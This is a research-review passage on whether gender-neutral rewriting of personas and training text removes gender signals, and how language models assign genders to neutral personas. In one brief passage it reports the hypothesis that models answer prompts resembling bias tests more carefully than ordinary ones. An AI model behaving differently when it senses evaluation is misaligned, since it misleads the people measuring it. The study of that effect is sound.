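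### Earlier evidence from biographies and résumés

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) reported the same problem years earlier. The researchers collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr", and trained classifiers to predict each person's gender from the remaining text.

Their test was stricter than the Buffalo one because it removed the job as a clue to gender. They kept the 21 occupations with enough people of both genders and drew 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each for training, with a test set balanced in the same way. Guessing would be right half the time. A bag-of-words model identified gender correctly 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, so men and women in the same job had somewhat different biographies.

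These figures probably overstate what a thorough neutral rewriting would leave behind. The words that helped the neural network most were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", all gender markers that the deletion list didn't include. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word's correlation with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words wasn't feasible.

The remaining clues affected predictions of people's occupations. With names and pronouns present, a classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Deleting names and pronouns narrowed such gaps without noticeably reducing accuracy, but the gaps still tended to favour whichever gender was already more common in the job. The correlation between the gap and the job's gender balance fell from between 0.82 and 0.86 to between 0.71 and 0.74, depending on the classifier.

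*TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) reports that RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, could predict gender with over 90% accuracy from the same kind of biography without such markers. The newer model may account for part of the difference. The rest may come from the test, if it kept the usual mix of jobs, because the model could then use a person's job as a clue.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tried to find out how much text must be deleted from a résumé to hide the applicant's gender. They had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, along with each applicant's self-reported gender. They paired each man with a woman who had the same degree and field, similar experience and similar skills, which left 348,000 résumés. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen man as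 more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect classification gives 1.

| Removed from the résumés | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names and contact details | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most telling features | BigBird | 0.78 |
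| Also the 10,000 most telling features | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most telling features | BigBird | 0.54 |

BigBird, a neural network for long documents, recovered much of the performance the simpler classifier had lost. Even the lowest figures are best-case estimates of the gender information left, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain BigBird after each deletion, and a retrained model might have found other clues.

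Words that signaled gender included "forklift", "scout" and "fantasy" for men, and "ballet", "skincare" and "receptionist" for women. The way applicants described their work was also a clue, with "aggressively" pointing to a man and "collaboratively" to a woman. As with the biographies, some explicitly gendered words remained, because "actress" and "his" were missing from the list of words to delete.

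The deletions also removed useful information. Parasurama and Sedoc trained a second model to predict which applicants would get a callback. They could lower the AUROC for gender to about 0.7 without hurting that model, but hiding gender completely made it useless. Persona makers face a similar limit, since removing a persona's job, hobbies and habits removes its character along with the gender clues.

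*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) found a clearly weaker signal than the one in the Buffalo obituaries. The researchers replaced every applicant's name and pronouns with female ones in letters for a medical training programme. Models still guessed the applicant's actual gender with 63% accuracy, and with 60% after the researchers had masked the most telling words. The margin above chance depends on the share of men among the applicants.

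### Why related words keep their gender

Parasurama and Sedoc also tried debiased word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), but these lowered the AUROC only from 0.68 to 0.67. Gonen and Goldberg had already explained in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) why such methods achieve so little.

One common method defines the gender bias of a word *w* as

bias(*w*) = *w* · (*he* − *she*),

where each word stands for its vector. Debiasing removes the part of every neutral word's vector that lies along this direction. "Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he". But it stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because words resemble each other in many ways besides gender. Suppose that the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" is 0.50, of which 0.04 comes from the gender direction. Removing that direction leaves a similarity of about 0.46.

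Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, leaving out inherently gendered ones such as "mother", and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity. Before debiasing, the groups matched the words' original gender almost perfectly. They still matched for 92.5% of the words after one debiasing method and 85.6% after another. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly classified the original gender of 89% of them after the first method and 97% after the second.

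These are the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, so the figures would be lower for ordinary words. But the same thing can happen in persona text. Deleting "she" can still leave nurses indirectly linked to women through words such as "caring".

### Rewriting whole biographies

If the clues are spread over the whole text, an editor could rewrite all of it. Soundararajan and Delany (2025), in *GenWriter*, tried this with biographies of nurses and surgeons from De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection. Their method borrows sentences from people of the other gender:

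1. Split 500 biographies into sentences, and label each by the person's gender and by topic (basic details, education, work or private life).
2. Have GPT-4o replace specific details with placeholders, as in "[Name of the Person] is a [Occupation] in [Location]".
3. For each sentence in a woman's biography, find the most similar sentence on the same topic from a man's, and vice versa. If none is similar enough, keep the original.
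4. Have GPT-4o fill the placeholders with details from the biography.

GenWriter deliberately keeps names and pronouns, so it is nearly the opposite of neutral rewriting. To test it, Soundararajan and Delany trained a BERT classifier on 300 biographies to tell nurses from surgeons. For each job, they then measured the difference between the shares of men and women it classified correctly.

| Training text | Gap for nurses | Gap for surgeons | Accuracy |
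|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.09 | 0.08 | 89.6% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o alone | −0.05 | 0.07 | 85.1% |
| Rewritten by GenWriter | −0.01 | 0.03 | 89.2% |

A negative gap means that the classifier recognised a larger share of the women than of the men. Soundararajan and Delany report that the gap shrank by 89% for nurses and 62% for surgeons. The figure for nurses is imprecise, since rounding alone could put it anywhere between 82% and 95%, and a difference of 0.01 in the gap corresponds to only about five of the 502 male nurses in the test. The improvement is still substantial, and GenWriter did much better than GPT-4o alone, which tended to add flattering words such as "dedicated" and "skilled".

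A classifier may still be able to predict gender from the rewritten text, though Soundararajan and Delany did not test this. If women's biographies now consist of sentences from men's biographies and vice versa, the classifier could learn the reversed pattern. The swap does break the usual link between female names and typically female phrasing, which is useful for classifying jobs but doesn't make anyone's gender harder to guess.

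The rewriting also changes the content. "She is rated highly by her patients" became a claim about an average of "[Rating] stars out of [Total]", with the placeholders unfilled because the biography gave no numbers. The rewriting added an unnamed specialisation to a nurse's master's degree. Such changes are errors in a real person's biography. They matter less for invented personas, since the maker can fill the gaps freely, but each added detail still changes the character slightly.

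### Writing style as a clue

Many personas are written in the first person, so they have a style as well as content. "I guess I'm good with dogs, aren't I?" and "I train dogs" convey much the same fact in different styles. Linguists have found that women, on average, use more hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and expressive adjectives ("lovely"), and say "we" more often. Neutral rewriting leaves all of these cues in place.

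In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether such features change language models' answers. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in a feminine and a masculine style. Four models, all now old, answered both versions. For emails and job applications, the feminine style generally led to plainer and less formal answers.

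Van Koevering and Field then added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female first name. The name made no significant difference to the answers, while the style effects remained. Inside a small Llama model, a simple classifier could identify the style with 98.8% accuracy but the name's gender with only 71.7%. A dataset maker who removes the names and keeps the style may be removing the weaker clue, at least for this kind of task. Names do matter for guessing a person's occupation, as *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* showed using millions of prompts.

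The experiment concerns people who write to a model, not people described in a text. It also doesn't establish that the models inferred a gender, because they may have just answered casual requests casually. Van Koevering and Field checked for this and found that a feature of the request, such as its length or readability, explained at most 34% of the variation in the same feature of the answer. That rules out exact copying but not a general adjustment to the user's tone. The rewritten requests were also more extreme than real ones, which very rarely contain tag questions. In addition, a plainer email isn't necessarily worse.

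### One line or a full profile

Most of this evidence comes from texts that are longer and more detailed than a typical persona. The median biography in *Bias in Bios* has 72 tokens, and the average obituary in the Buffalo study is more than ten times as long. A short persona has room for fewer clues, so its gender may be harder to guess.

For a one-line persona, the objection is largely right. The only clue in "I am a police officer" is the job, which at odds of 4 to 1 lets a reader guess the gender with 80% accuracy. "I am a teacher and I like hiking" may allow little more than 50%. If the dataset also has as many men as women in each job, the job no longer helps the reader guess. The balanced test by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that little might then remain, since a whole biography gave 68.2% accuracy, about the same as a single clue at odds of 2 to 1.

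A few added details can reveal gender in an otherwise neutral text. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore without names or genders, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. They tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could identify the gender. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.47 with only the languages, about the same as random guessing. It rose to 0.77 with activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women, so ordinary hobbies would reveal less. But persona generators often produce stereotyped details too.

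Many weak clues can also reveal gender when combined. Starting from even odds, ten independent clues that each favour men by only 1.2 to 1 give odds of 6.2 to 1, or an 86% probability that the persona is a man. If five of them favour women by the same ratio instead, the clues cancel out and the probability stays at 50%.

The number of gender clues a full profile adds depends on how its maker wrote it. ComperDial's profiles have up to 16 attributes, but these came from PeaCoK, which derived them from the role before anyone had assigned a gender. A classifier that already uses the role therefore can't predict the assigned gender any better by adding these attributes, even if they seem masculine to a reader.

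When a model knows a persona's gender as it writes, its word choices can still reveal it. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave several models 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles, each combined with 40 male and female names, and had them write German résumés. The researchers then removed the names and neutralised the gendered job titles. Classifiers could still reliably tell the résumés written for men from those written for women, although the qualifications were identical. The clues were mostly choices between neutral German words with the same meaning. A persona maker can avoid this particular leak by having the model write the profile before the name and gender are added.

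## How language models assign a gender to neutral personas

Dataset makers often ask a language model to write a biography, dialogue or story from a finished persona. These texts usually need details that a neutral persona lacks, such as a name. The model supplies them from what it learned in training, so a gender that an editor removed from the persona can return in the generated text.

### Where a gender enters

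Suppose that a model receives the persona "a police officer who likes hiking" and writes: "Daniel Ortiz has been a police officer for twelve years. He spends most weekends hiking with his wife, Laura." Three additions give the officer a gender:

- The name. A biography nearly always needs one, and most first names suggest a gender.
- The pronoun. Even if the prompt forbids names, a third-person text about one person soon needs "he", "she" or "they".
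- The family role. A first-person dialogue can do without "he" and "she", but many readers will assume that an officer who mentions "my wife" is a man. The other speaker can add a gender too, for instance by calling the officer "sir".

The name largely settles the rest, because each later word depends on the ones before it. Leaving ambiguous names aside, the chance that the officer becomes a man is the combined probability of all the men's names:

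P(man | persona) = Σ P(name | persona), summed over men's names.

After "Daniel", the model is almost certain to write "he", and "wife" becomes much likelier than "husband".

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, can turn a preference into a near-certainty. If a model gives "he" a probability of *p* and "she" the remaining 1 − *p*, then at temperature *T* it writes "he" with probability

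*p*^(1/*T*) / [*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)].

With *p* = 0.8, this gives 80% men at a temperature of 1, 94% at 0.5 and 99.9% at 0.2. A dataset maker who lowers the temperature to get tidier text may therefore lose most of the female officers. The same effect occurs when a model generates mostly women. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, OLMo 3 made most characters female in many jobs, and raising the temperature lowered the odds of a female character.

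### Rewriting texts with and without pronouns

*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models add a gender when they rewrite a text. A hundred native English speakers wrote 640 texts, averaging 66 words, each about someone identified by a name, a job, a title or a family word. The texts used "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old, rewrote every text once as journalism and once as humour. The researchers counted an error when the new version added a gendered pronoun or changed the person's gender, but they always accepted "they" or no pronoun.

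When the original text contained "he" or "she", the error rate was below 5%. When it contained "they" or no pronoun, errors were common and followed stereotypes, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For nouns that suggest neither gender, such as "healthcare worker", the models added "he" more often than "she". One text used no pronouns for a social worker, and a model called the social worker "the nice lady".

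Some of these errors are debatable. One text refers to "Mrs. Thompson" as "they", and GPT-4o changed the pronoun to "she". The study counts this as misgendering, but most readers would say that "Mrs." already indicates a gender. Titles and family words produced more errors than names and occupations, so the overall rates probably overstate the problem for personas that give only a job.

The models also assigned genders to people other than the main character. One writer, who had strayed onto park land while hunting, became a hunter who "found himself" in trouble. Another was engaged to Kelsey, whom the text refers to as "her", and Gemini described the writer as "an honest man". A partner's gender can determine the persona's gender if the model defaults to couples of a man and a woman.

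Singular "they" caused a different error. A roofer who "came pretty quickly" became "these guys". A persona that an editor has rewritten with "they" may therefore appear in the model's output as several people.

### Which gender a model prefers

The gender that a language model assigns most often depends on the model, the language and the kind of character. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) had eight models write German descriptions of a fictional person with no stated job, trait or hobby. They collected about 2,000 descriptions per model from six prompts. Four models described women more often and four described men more often, with the share of women ranging from 28% for Mistral Nemo to 93% for Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also produced more women than men in the personality experiment by Amidei and colleagues.

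Even the word for "person" affected which gender the models assigned. German has two common neutral nouns, "die Person", which is grammatically feminine, and "der Mensch" (human being), which is grammatically masculine. Neither indicates a person's actual gender, yet three of the models gave the invented person the same gender as the noun about 80% of the time.

Gnadt and colleagues don't break the share of women down by noun, but it can be estimated. If each noun appears in half of the prompts, *F* is the overall share of women and *A* is the share of matches, then

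P(woman | "die Person") = *F* + *A* − ½ and P(woman | "der Mensch") = *F* − *A* + ½.

| Model | Women overall | Matches | Estimate for "die Person" | Estimate for "der Mensch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 80% | 94% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 77% | 98% | 44% |
| Mistral Nemo | 28% | 65% | 43% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93% | 53% | 96% | 90% |

On these estimates, replacing one neutral noun with another would change GPT-4o mini's population from mostly female to mostly male. The estimates also explain why Claude had few matches. It wrote about women so often that the choice of noun could make little difference.

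A second German test added a stereotypical clue, such as work on a construction site. The gender of the invented person matched the stereotype in 58% to 68% of the descriptions, depending on the model. A match rate of 50% would mean no preference. The clues clearly had an effect, but most models' general preference for one gender was at least as strong.

Language models favour male characters even in stories about animals with no human job. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) analysed 23,800 stories about animals with human qualities, written by six models. In 57.2% of them, the model used "it" or gave the animal no gender. When a model did assign a gender, the animal was male 95% of the time. Only two of the stories used "they" for a single animal. GPT-5.1 made the main character male in 65.2% of its stories, compared with 39.8% in similar stories completed by people. These results don't transfer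 directly to personas, because a writer can call an animal "it" but not a person.

### One gender per job

Adding a job to the prompt can make a model's choice of gender almost completely predictable. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium each produced 10,000 profiles per occupation, and DeepSeek V3.1 produced 1,000. The prompt named only the job and the country, but the answer had to include a name and a gender. Each request was separate, so a model could not balance one profile against the previous one.

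For DeepSeek and Mistral, every profile had the same gender in the typical occupation. GPT-4 gave 99% of the profiles the same gender, and Gemini 89%. The researchers also calculated the entropy of the gender split,

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of women. H is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone has the same gender. It averaged 0.66 in the actual workforce, but only 0.15 for Mistral, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for Gemini.

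The majority gender in a model's profiles for an occupation usually matched the real majority, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation it was reversed. Twenty of these reversals turned a male majority into a female one. Women are 23% of American chefs, but were between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the profiles. Gemini made women 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers, compared with 20% and 15% in the workforce. Truck drivers, construction workers and electricians were even more heavily male in the profiles than in reality.

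The evidence that models concentrate on one gender per job is much stronger than the evidence that they produce too many or too few women overall. The paper describes women as modestly overrepresented on average, but a regression on all four models puts them 6.1 percentage points below their workforce share in a typical occupation. Separate regressions put women above their workforce share for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral and below it for Gemini, even though Gemini produces many female engineers.

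Neutral rewriting can make this concentration worse. Suppose a dataset contains 90 policemen and 10 policewomen, with matching pronouns. A model that expands these personas will probably keep most of the genders, given the low error rate in *ProText* for texts with "he" or "she". After neutral rewriting, the dataset contains 100 police officers with no stated gender, and a model that assigns a single gender to each job may make them all men, including the ten who were women.

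OLMo 3 produced more women overall after post-training, but its ranking of jobs stayed stereotyped. The odds of a female character were 2.3 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, then 2.77 and 3.14 times after the two later stages. An increase in the odds changes the percentage of women most for jobs that were not already almost all male or almost all female. Odds 3.14 times as high would raise a group from 20% women to 44%, but would raise a group with 1% women to only 3%. The differences between jobs were far larger than the effect of training. The odds of a woman were about 1,400 times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter.

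In the OLMo 3 study, a university degree also doubled the odds that a character in the same job was female. An editor who adds a degree to a neutral persona may therefore change its likely gender without using any gendered word.

### Different descriptions for the same job

*More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) examines personas and biographies that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B wrote for people in 63 occupations. When the prompt gave no gender, the models produced more women than men in most occupations, and a larger share of women than in the workforce. GPT-3.5 and Llama produced no non-binary people, and GPT-4o mini produced none in 35 of the 63 occupations. Equal numbers of men and women would not guarantee that a model describes them alike.

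The researchers sorted the descriptions by gender, using pronouns and titles such as "Ms.", and found the words that distinguished women from men in each occupation. They did the same with descriptions for which the prompt had specified a gender. In every occupation and model they could analyse, the women a model described when no gender was specified resembled those it described when asked for a woman, and the same was true of men. The gender a model chose was therefore related to the rest of the description.

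Words related to empathy, yoga, diversity, advocacy and inspiration were more typical of the women, and words related to sports were more typical of the men. Mickel and colleagues grouped the distinguishing words into 1,500 clusters and report that 90% of them were at least 50% more common for one gender. That figure is less striking than it sounds because they built the clusters from words that already distinguished men from women. The 30 clusters that recurred across several occupations in every model are better evidence of a general pattern.

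OLMo 3's stories differed less by gender. When the base model assigned the gender itself, its stories about women and men didn't differ significantly in sentiment, regard or variety of wording, and post-training affected both in much the same way. But these measures could easily miss a difference in content, since a story about a cheerful engineer who does yoga may score the same as one about a cheerful engineer who plays basketball.

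Some details did not vary with gender. In the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected, GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries. In the occupations with suitable official data, the actual median gap was $7,592 a year in favour of men. A model can therefore reproduce one gender difference and leave out another, so checking a single attribute isn't enough.

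### Names and jobs influence each other

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* suggests that a persona's job can lead a model to assign a gender to an ambiguous first name. Names such as Alex, which the rewriting prompt by You and colleagues suggests, may therefore not keep a persona neutral. An, Baumler and colleagues tested 470 first names in four small open models. They asked each model whether a person was male or female, with and without a sentence about the person's job. Jobs held mostly by women raised the probability of "female", and jobs held mostly by men lowered it. In three of the four models, this effect was largest for ambiguous names and small for clearly male or female names.

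The same shift appeared inside the models. The researchers calculated a gender direction from the vectors of nine word pairs, such as "she" and "he". A name's position along this direction moved towards the female end after "nurse" and towards the male end after "comedian".

Names also influenced which job a model predicted. The researchers removed the original names and pronouns from biographies, then inserted different names into the same texts. Llama 3.1 8B recognised dietitians more often when the name was feminine, with a correlation of 0.68 between a name's femininity and the model's accuracy. For pastors, the correlation was −0.55. One biography describes an author of Christian devotional books for sports fans. Llama correctly answered "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan, but answered "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Margarete.

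The position of a name inside the model only partly predicted these errors. Across occupations, this internal measure correlated with the bias in the answers at 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral. For some jobs, it missed a bias or suggested one that the answers didn't show, so finding out how a model will treat a persona still requires testing its output.

A multi-step pipeline can compound the two effects. One model might give a police officer a man's name because of the job, and a second might then choose the officer's previous career because of the name. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned the job of engineer to 95.2% of the people with men's names.

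### No steady improvement in newer models

The Persona Brainstorm Audit by Cao and colleagues collected 120,000 personas from 12 models, so successive models from the same company can be compared. It measures the association between attributes with a rescaled Cramér's V, where values above 1 count as very high. The average in the table covers all 16 pairs of attributes, including those involving names, ethnicity and sexual orientation.

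| Model | Gender and occupation | Average of all 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 1.07 | 0.95 |

The scores fell and then rose. Larger models didn't consistently score lower either. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its series, scored lower for gender and occupation (0.78) than GPT-5, but among the GPT-4.1 models, the largest had the lowest average.

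The association between gender and interests was also strong, averaging 1.01 across the 12 models, while the associations with education and social class were much weaker. In the hiking example, the hobby may therefore predict the model's choice of gender as well as the job does. These associations appeared even though each request asked for 20 diverse profiles, so the models could have varied the genders within each list.

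The results show that replacing a model with its successor doesn't necessarily weaken these associations. They don't show whether GPT-5 is closer to the actual workforce than its predecessor or further from it, because the audit uses no population figures. OpenAI has since released newer models, and the audit can't be used to predict how they behave.

### What neutral input can change

These studies describe three problems. A model may produce too few women, as with electricians, or too many, as with chefs. It may also describe women and men in stereotyped ways, whatever their numbers.

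Neutral input can change how many men and women appear in a dataset, but the dataset maker doesn't control the direction of the change. Without "policeman" or "policewoman" in the input, the model can write about either a man or a woman, and the result depends on which it tends to write about for that job. A model that tends to write about women would correct a shortage of female engineers but could worsen a surplus of female nurses.

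Stereotyped descriptions are harder to influence through the input. Once a model has given a persona a woman's name, that name can lead it to add yoga and empathy to the description, even if the original persona mentioned neither. Neutral input prevents this only if the model also leaves the persona's gender unspecified in its output.

### Instructions and later checks

A dataset maker could tell the model to avoid gendered names, pronouns and family words, and there is some evidence that such prompts help. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" under different prompts. When a prompt contained instructions and mentioned gender, the models shifted towards "they" and away from "he". Only 1.5% of the continuations with singular "they" later stated a gender.

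The study's explanation is that such prompts resemble a test for gender bias, and that models may have learned to answer these tests more carefully. The reason hardly matters to someone who only wants neutral text, but if the explanation is right, bias tests can understate how biased a model is in ordinary use.

General appeals to fairness seem to work less well. Cao and colleagues added an instruction to represent diversity in gender and other attributes, avoid stereotypes and keep descriptions neutral, but none of the 16 associations fell significantly. The test had only one pair of scores per model, so it could easily miss a modest improvement, and the original prompt already asked for diverse profiles. Neither version told the models to leave gender out, so the result is a reason to doubt only vague instructions.

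A model may also replace the neutral pronouns it is given. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, most models continued a text more reliably with "he" or "she" than with "they". Claude 4 often "corrected" a pronoun to match the gender it associated with the person. A persona such as "Maria Zimmerman is a police officer. They run every morning" is prone to this correction, because an instruction to keep "they" has to counteract the gender the model associates with "Maria".

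A program can catch many of these failures by searching each text for gendered pronouns, family words and first names. It can then send those texts back to the model for another attempt. This works best with a model that often stays neutral anyway. In *Neutrality Bites*, OLMo 3 left the animal's gender open in 85.3% of its stories, while GPT-5.1 did so in at most 34.8%.

Discarding the stories that aren't neutral without replacing them changes the mix of jobs. If a model keeps 10% of its police stories and 40% of its teacher stories neutral, filtering 1,000 of each would leave 100 police officers and 400 teachers. The dataset's maker can avoid this by setting a quota for each job and generating stories until every quota is full, though the police stories would take about four times as many attempts as the teacher stories.

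## What training on cleaned text changes in a model

Training on neutral personas changes a model's weights, which putting a neutral persona in a prompt does not, so it might weaken the associations that lead the model to describe a police officer as a man. Much of the evidence comes from models trained on other kinds of cleaned text, such as news and web pages.

### Three tests for a trained model

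Bartl and Leavy measured the effect of neutral text with three tests that other researchers also use:

- CrowS-Pairs compares sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped version the higher probability. A score of 50 means no overall preference. The gender part has 262 pairs.
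- RedditBias uses 253 pairs from the forum Reddit, such as "his mom is seriously devoted to cleaning" and the same sentence with "dad". It compares their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. The score is a t-value, the average difference divided by its standard error. Zero is ideal, and a negative value indicates stereotyping.
- HONEST has the model complete sentences such as "The sister should work as a ...", then looks up the answers in a dictionary of hurtful words. The score is the share of hurtful completions, so zero is ideal.

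HONEST doesn't measure stereotypes, so a model that made every sister a nurse and every brother an engineer would get a perfect score. CrowS-Pairs has a different weakness, since a model that chose at random would get the ideal score of 50. Writing "they" more often doesn't improve a model's score on CrowS-Pairs or RedditBias, because both compare only gendered versions of a sentence, so they can miss the most direct benefit of neutral rewriting.

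### Neutral text and three small models

Bartl and Leavy fine-tuned (further trained) three models that are now old on about 514,000 tokens of news, web text and Wikipedia, keeping only lines in which their program had replaced a gendered word. In one version, they replaced only nouns, using their 692-pair catalogue and an older list. In the other, they also changed "he" and "she" to "they", so that "He told newsmen" became "They told reporters". They trained each model on each version for one epoch (a single pass through the text) and for three epochs, in separate runs, making four runs per model.

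| Model | CrowS-Pairs, before → after | RedditBias, before → after | HONEST, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.87 → 54.20 to 54.96 | −1.28 → −2.01 to −0.77 | 0.140 → 0.101 to 0.124 |
| Phi-1.5 | 55.73 → 50.76 to 51.91 | −1.83 → −2.72 to −2.06 | 0.079 → 0.084 to 0.123 |
| RoBERTa | 60.15 → 49.04 to 56.32 | −0.50 → −2.62 to 0.22 | 0.035 → 0.012 to 0.044 |

CrowS-Pairs scores moved towards 50 in all twelve runs. Bartl and Leavy conclude that neutral text reduced stereotyping overall, though they note that the tests disagree. RedditBias scores moved away from zero in ten of the twelve runs, including all four for Phi-1.5, and HONEST scores improved in only six.

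Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. At its best on CrowS-Pairs, GPT-2 chose the stereotyped version in 142 pairs instead of 149. RoBERTa's best result was a larger drop of 29 pairs.

A model's overall bias score can improve while its score on one kind of sentence gets worse. CrowS-Pairs contains sentences that express a stereotype and sentences that contradict one, and Bartl and Leavy also report a score for each kind. After GPT-2 trained for one epoch on the text with neutral pronouns, its overall score improved from 56.87 to 54.96. Its score on the contradicting sentences fell from 62.14 to 49.51, but its score on the stereotype sentences rose from 53.46 to 58.94, further from the ideal.

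A general shift towards words for women would produce this pattern. In CrowS-Pairs, the sentence that expresses or contradicts a stereotype is usually about the disadvantaged group, here mostly women. A model that became more likely to write "she" in any sentence would therefore more often choose both "she is a bad driver", which counts as more stereotyping, and "she is a brilliant engineer", which counts as less. The model would have learned nothing about driving or engineering, and the two changes would largely cancel out in the total.

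The other runs support this explanation. For GPT-2 and Phi-1.5, adding neutral pronouns raised the score on the stereotype sentences and lowered the score on the contradicting ones in all four comparisons. The overall score changed by at most one pair. This may be because the original text contained more masculine than feminine pronouns, so rewriting removed more masculine ones. RoBERTa was less consistent, as neutral pronouns made its overall score worse after one epoch (56.32 instead of 50.19) and better after three (49.04 instead of 52.87).

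### Comparing with the original text

Bartl and Leavy's results table has no model that trained on the same text before rewriting. Their figures therefore combine the effect of neutral words with the effect of half a million more tokens of news and web pages. If *B* is a bias score, the change they measured has two parts:

*B*(neutral) − *B*(untrained) = [*B*(original) − *B*(untrained)] + [*B*(neutral) − *B*(original)].

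Here "untrained" means without the extra training. Only the last bracket is the effect of rewriting, and calculating it requires a model trained on the original text.

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) used a larger collection that Bartl and Leavy had published in an original and a neutral version, and fine-tuned newer models on each version. The largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, has more than five times as many parameters (internal numbers) as GPT-2 or Phi-1.5.

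| Model | Test | No further training | Original text | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | CrowS-Pairs | 52.5 | 51.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RedditBias | −1.42 | −1.17 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | HONEST | 0.158 | 0.182 | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CrowS-Pairs | 63.8 | 64.4 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RedditBias | −1.24 | −0.80 | −0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | HONEST | 0.208 | 0.146 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CrowS-Pairs | 64.1 | 60.3 | 64.1 |
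| Llama 3.1 8B | RedditBias | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HONEST | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.146 |

Training on neutral text improved six of the nine scores compared with no further training. Compared with training on the original text, it improved only three and made six worse. The clearest case is the RedditBias score of Llama 3.1 8B, which rose by 3.59 with the original text and by 3.28 with neutral text. Rewriting the text therefore made the score slightly worse, by 0.31.

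Görge and colleagues limited the original text to sentences with gendered words and matched its size to their gender-swapped datasets, but they don't state whether the neutral text was the same size. The table also has only one score for each condition, so small differences could be due to chance. The comparison is still strong evidence against crediting rewriting with every improvement that follows it.

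Neutral text did better in a fourth test. The models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a ...", with ten jobs stereotyped as female and ten as male, and the researchers counted masculine and feminine words in the completions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the feminine share for the female-stereotyped jobs was 71% before training on either text, 60% after training on the original text and 55% after training on the neutral text. The corresponding masculine shares for the male-stereotyped jobs were 79%, 80% and 77%. Across the three models, training on neutral text gave results closer to an even split than training on the original text in five of six comparisons, though usually by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

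The job test can detect larger changes. After Görge and colleagues replaced many masculine words in the training text with feminine ones and filtered out strong stereotypes, the masculine share for the male-stereotyped jobs fell to 53%. The feminine share for the female-stereotyped jobs was 74%, higher than before any of this training. They attribute this to the new examples, which showed women in more roles but didn't show men in traditionally female ones.

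Training on neutral text makes a model more likely to write "they" about police officers, but the text contains no examples of policewomen. Suppose that a model initially continues a sentence about an officer with "he" 60% of the time, "she" 10% and "they" 30%. After training on neutral text, the figures might be 12%, 2% and 86%. The model would then state a gender far less often, which is an improvement, but when it did, it would still be six times as likely to write "he" as "she".

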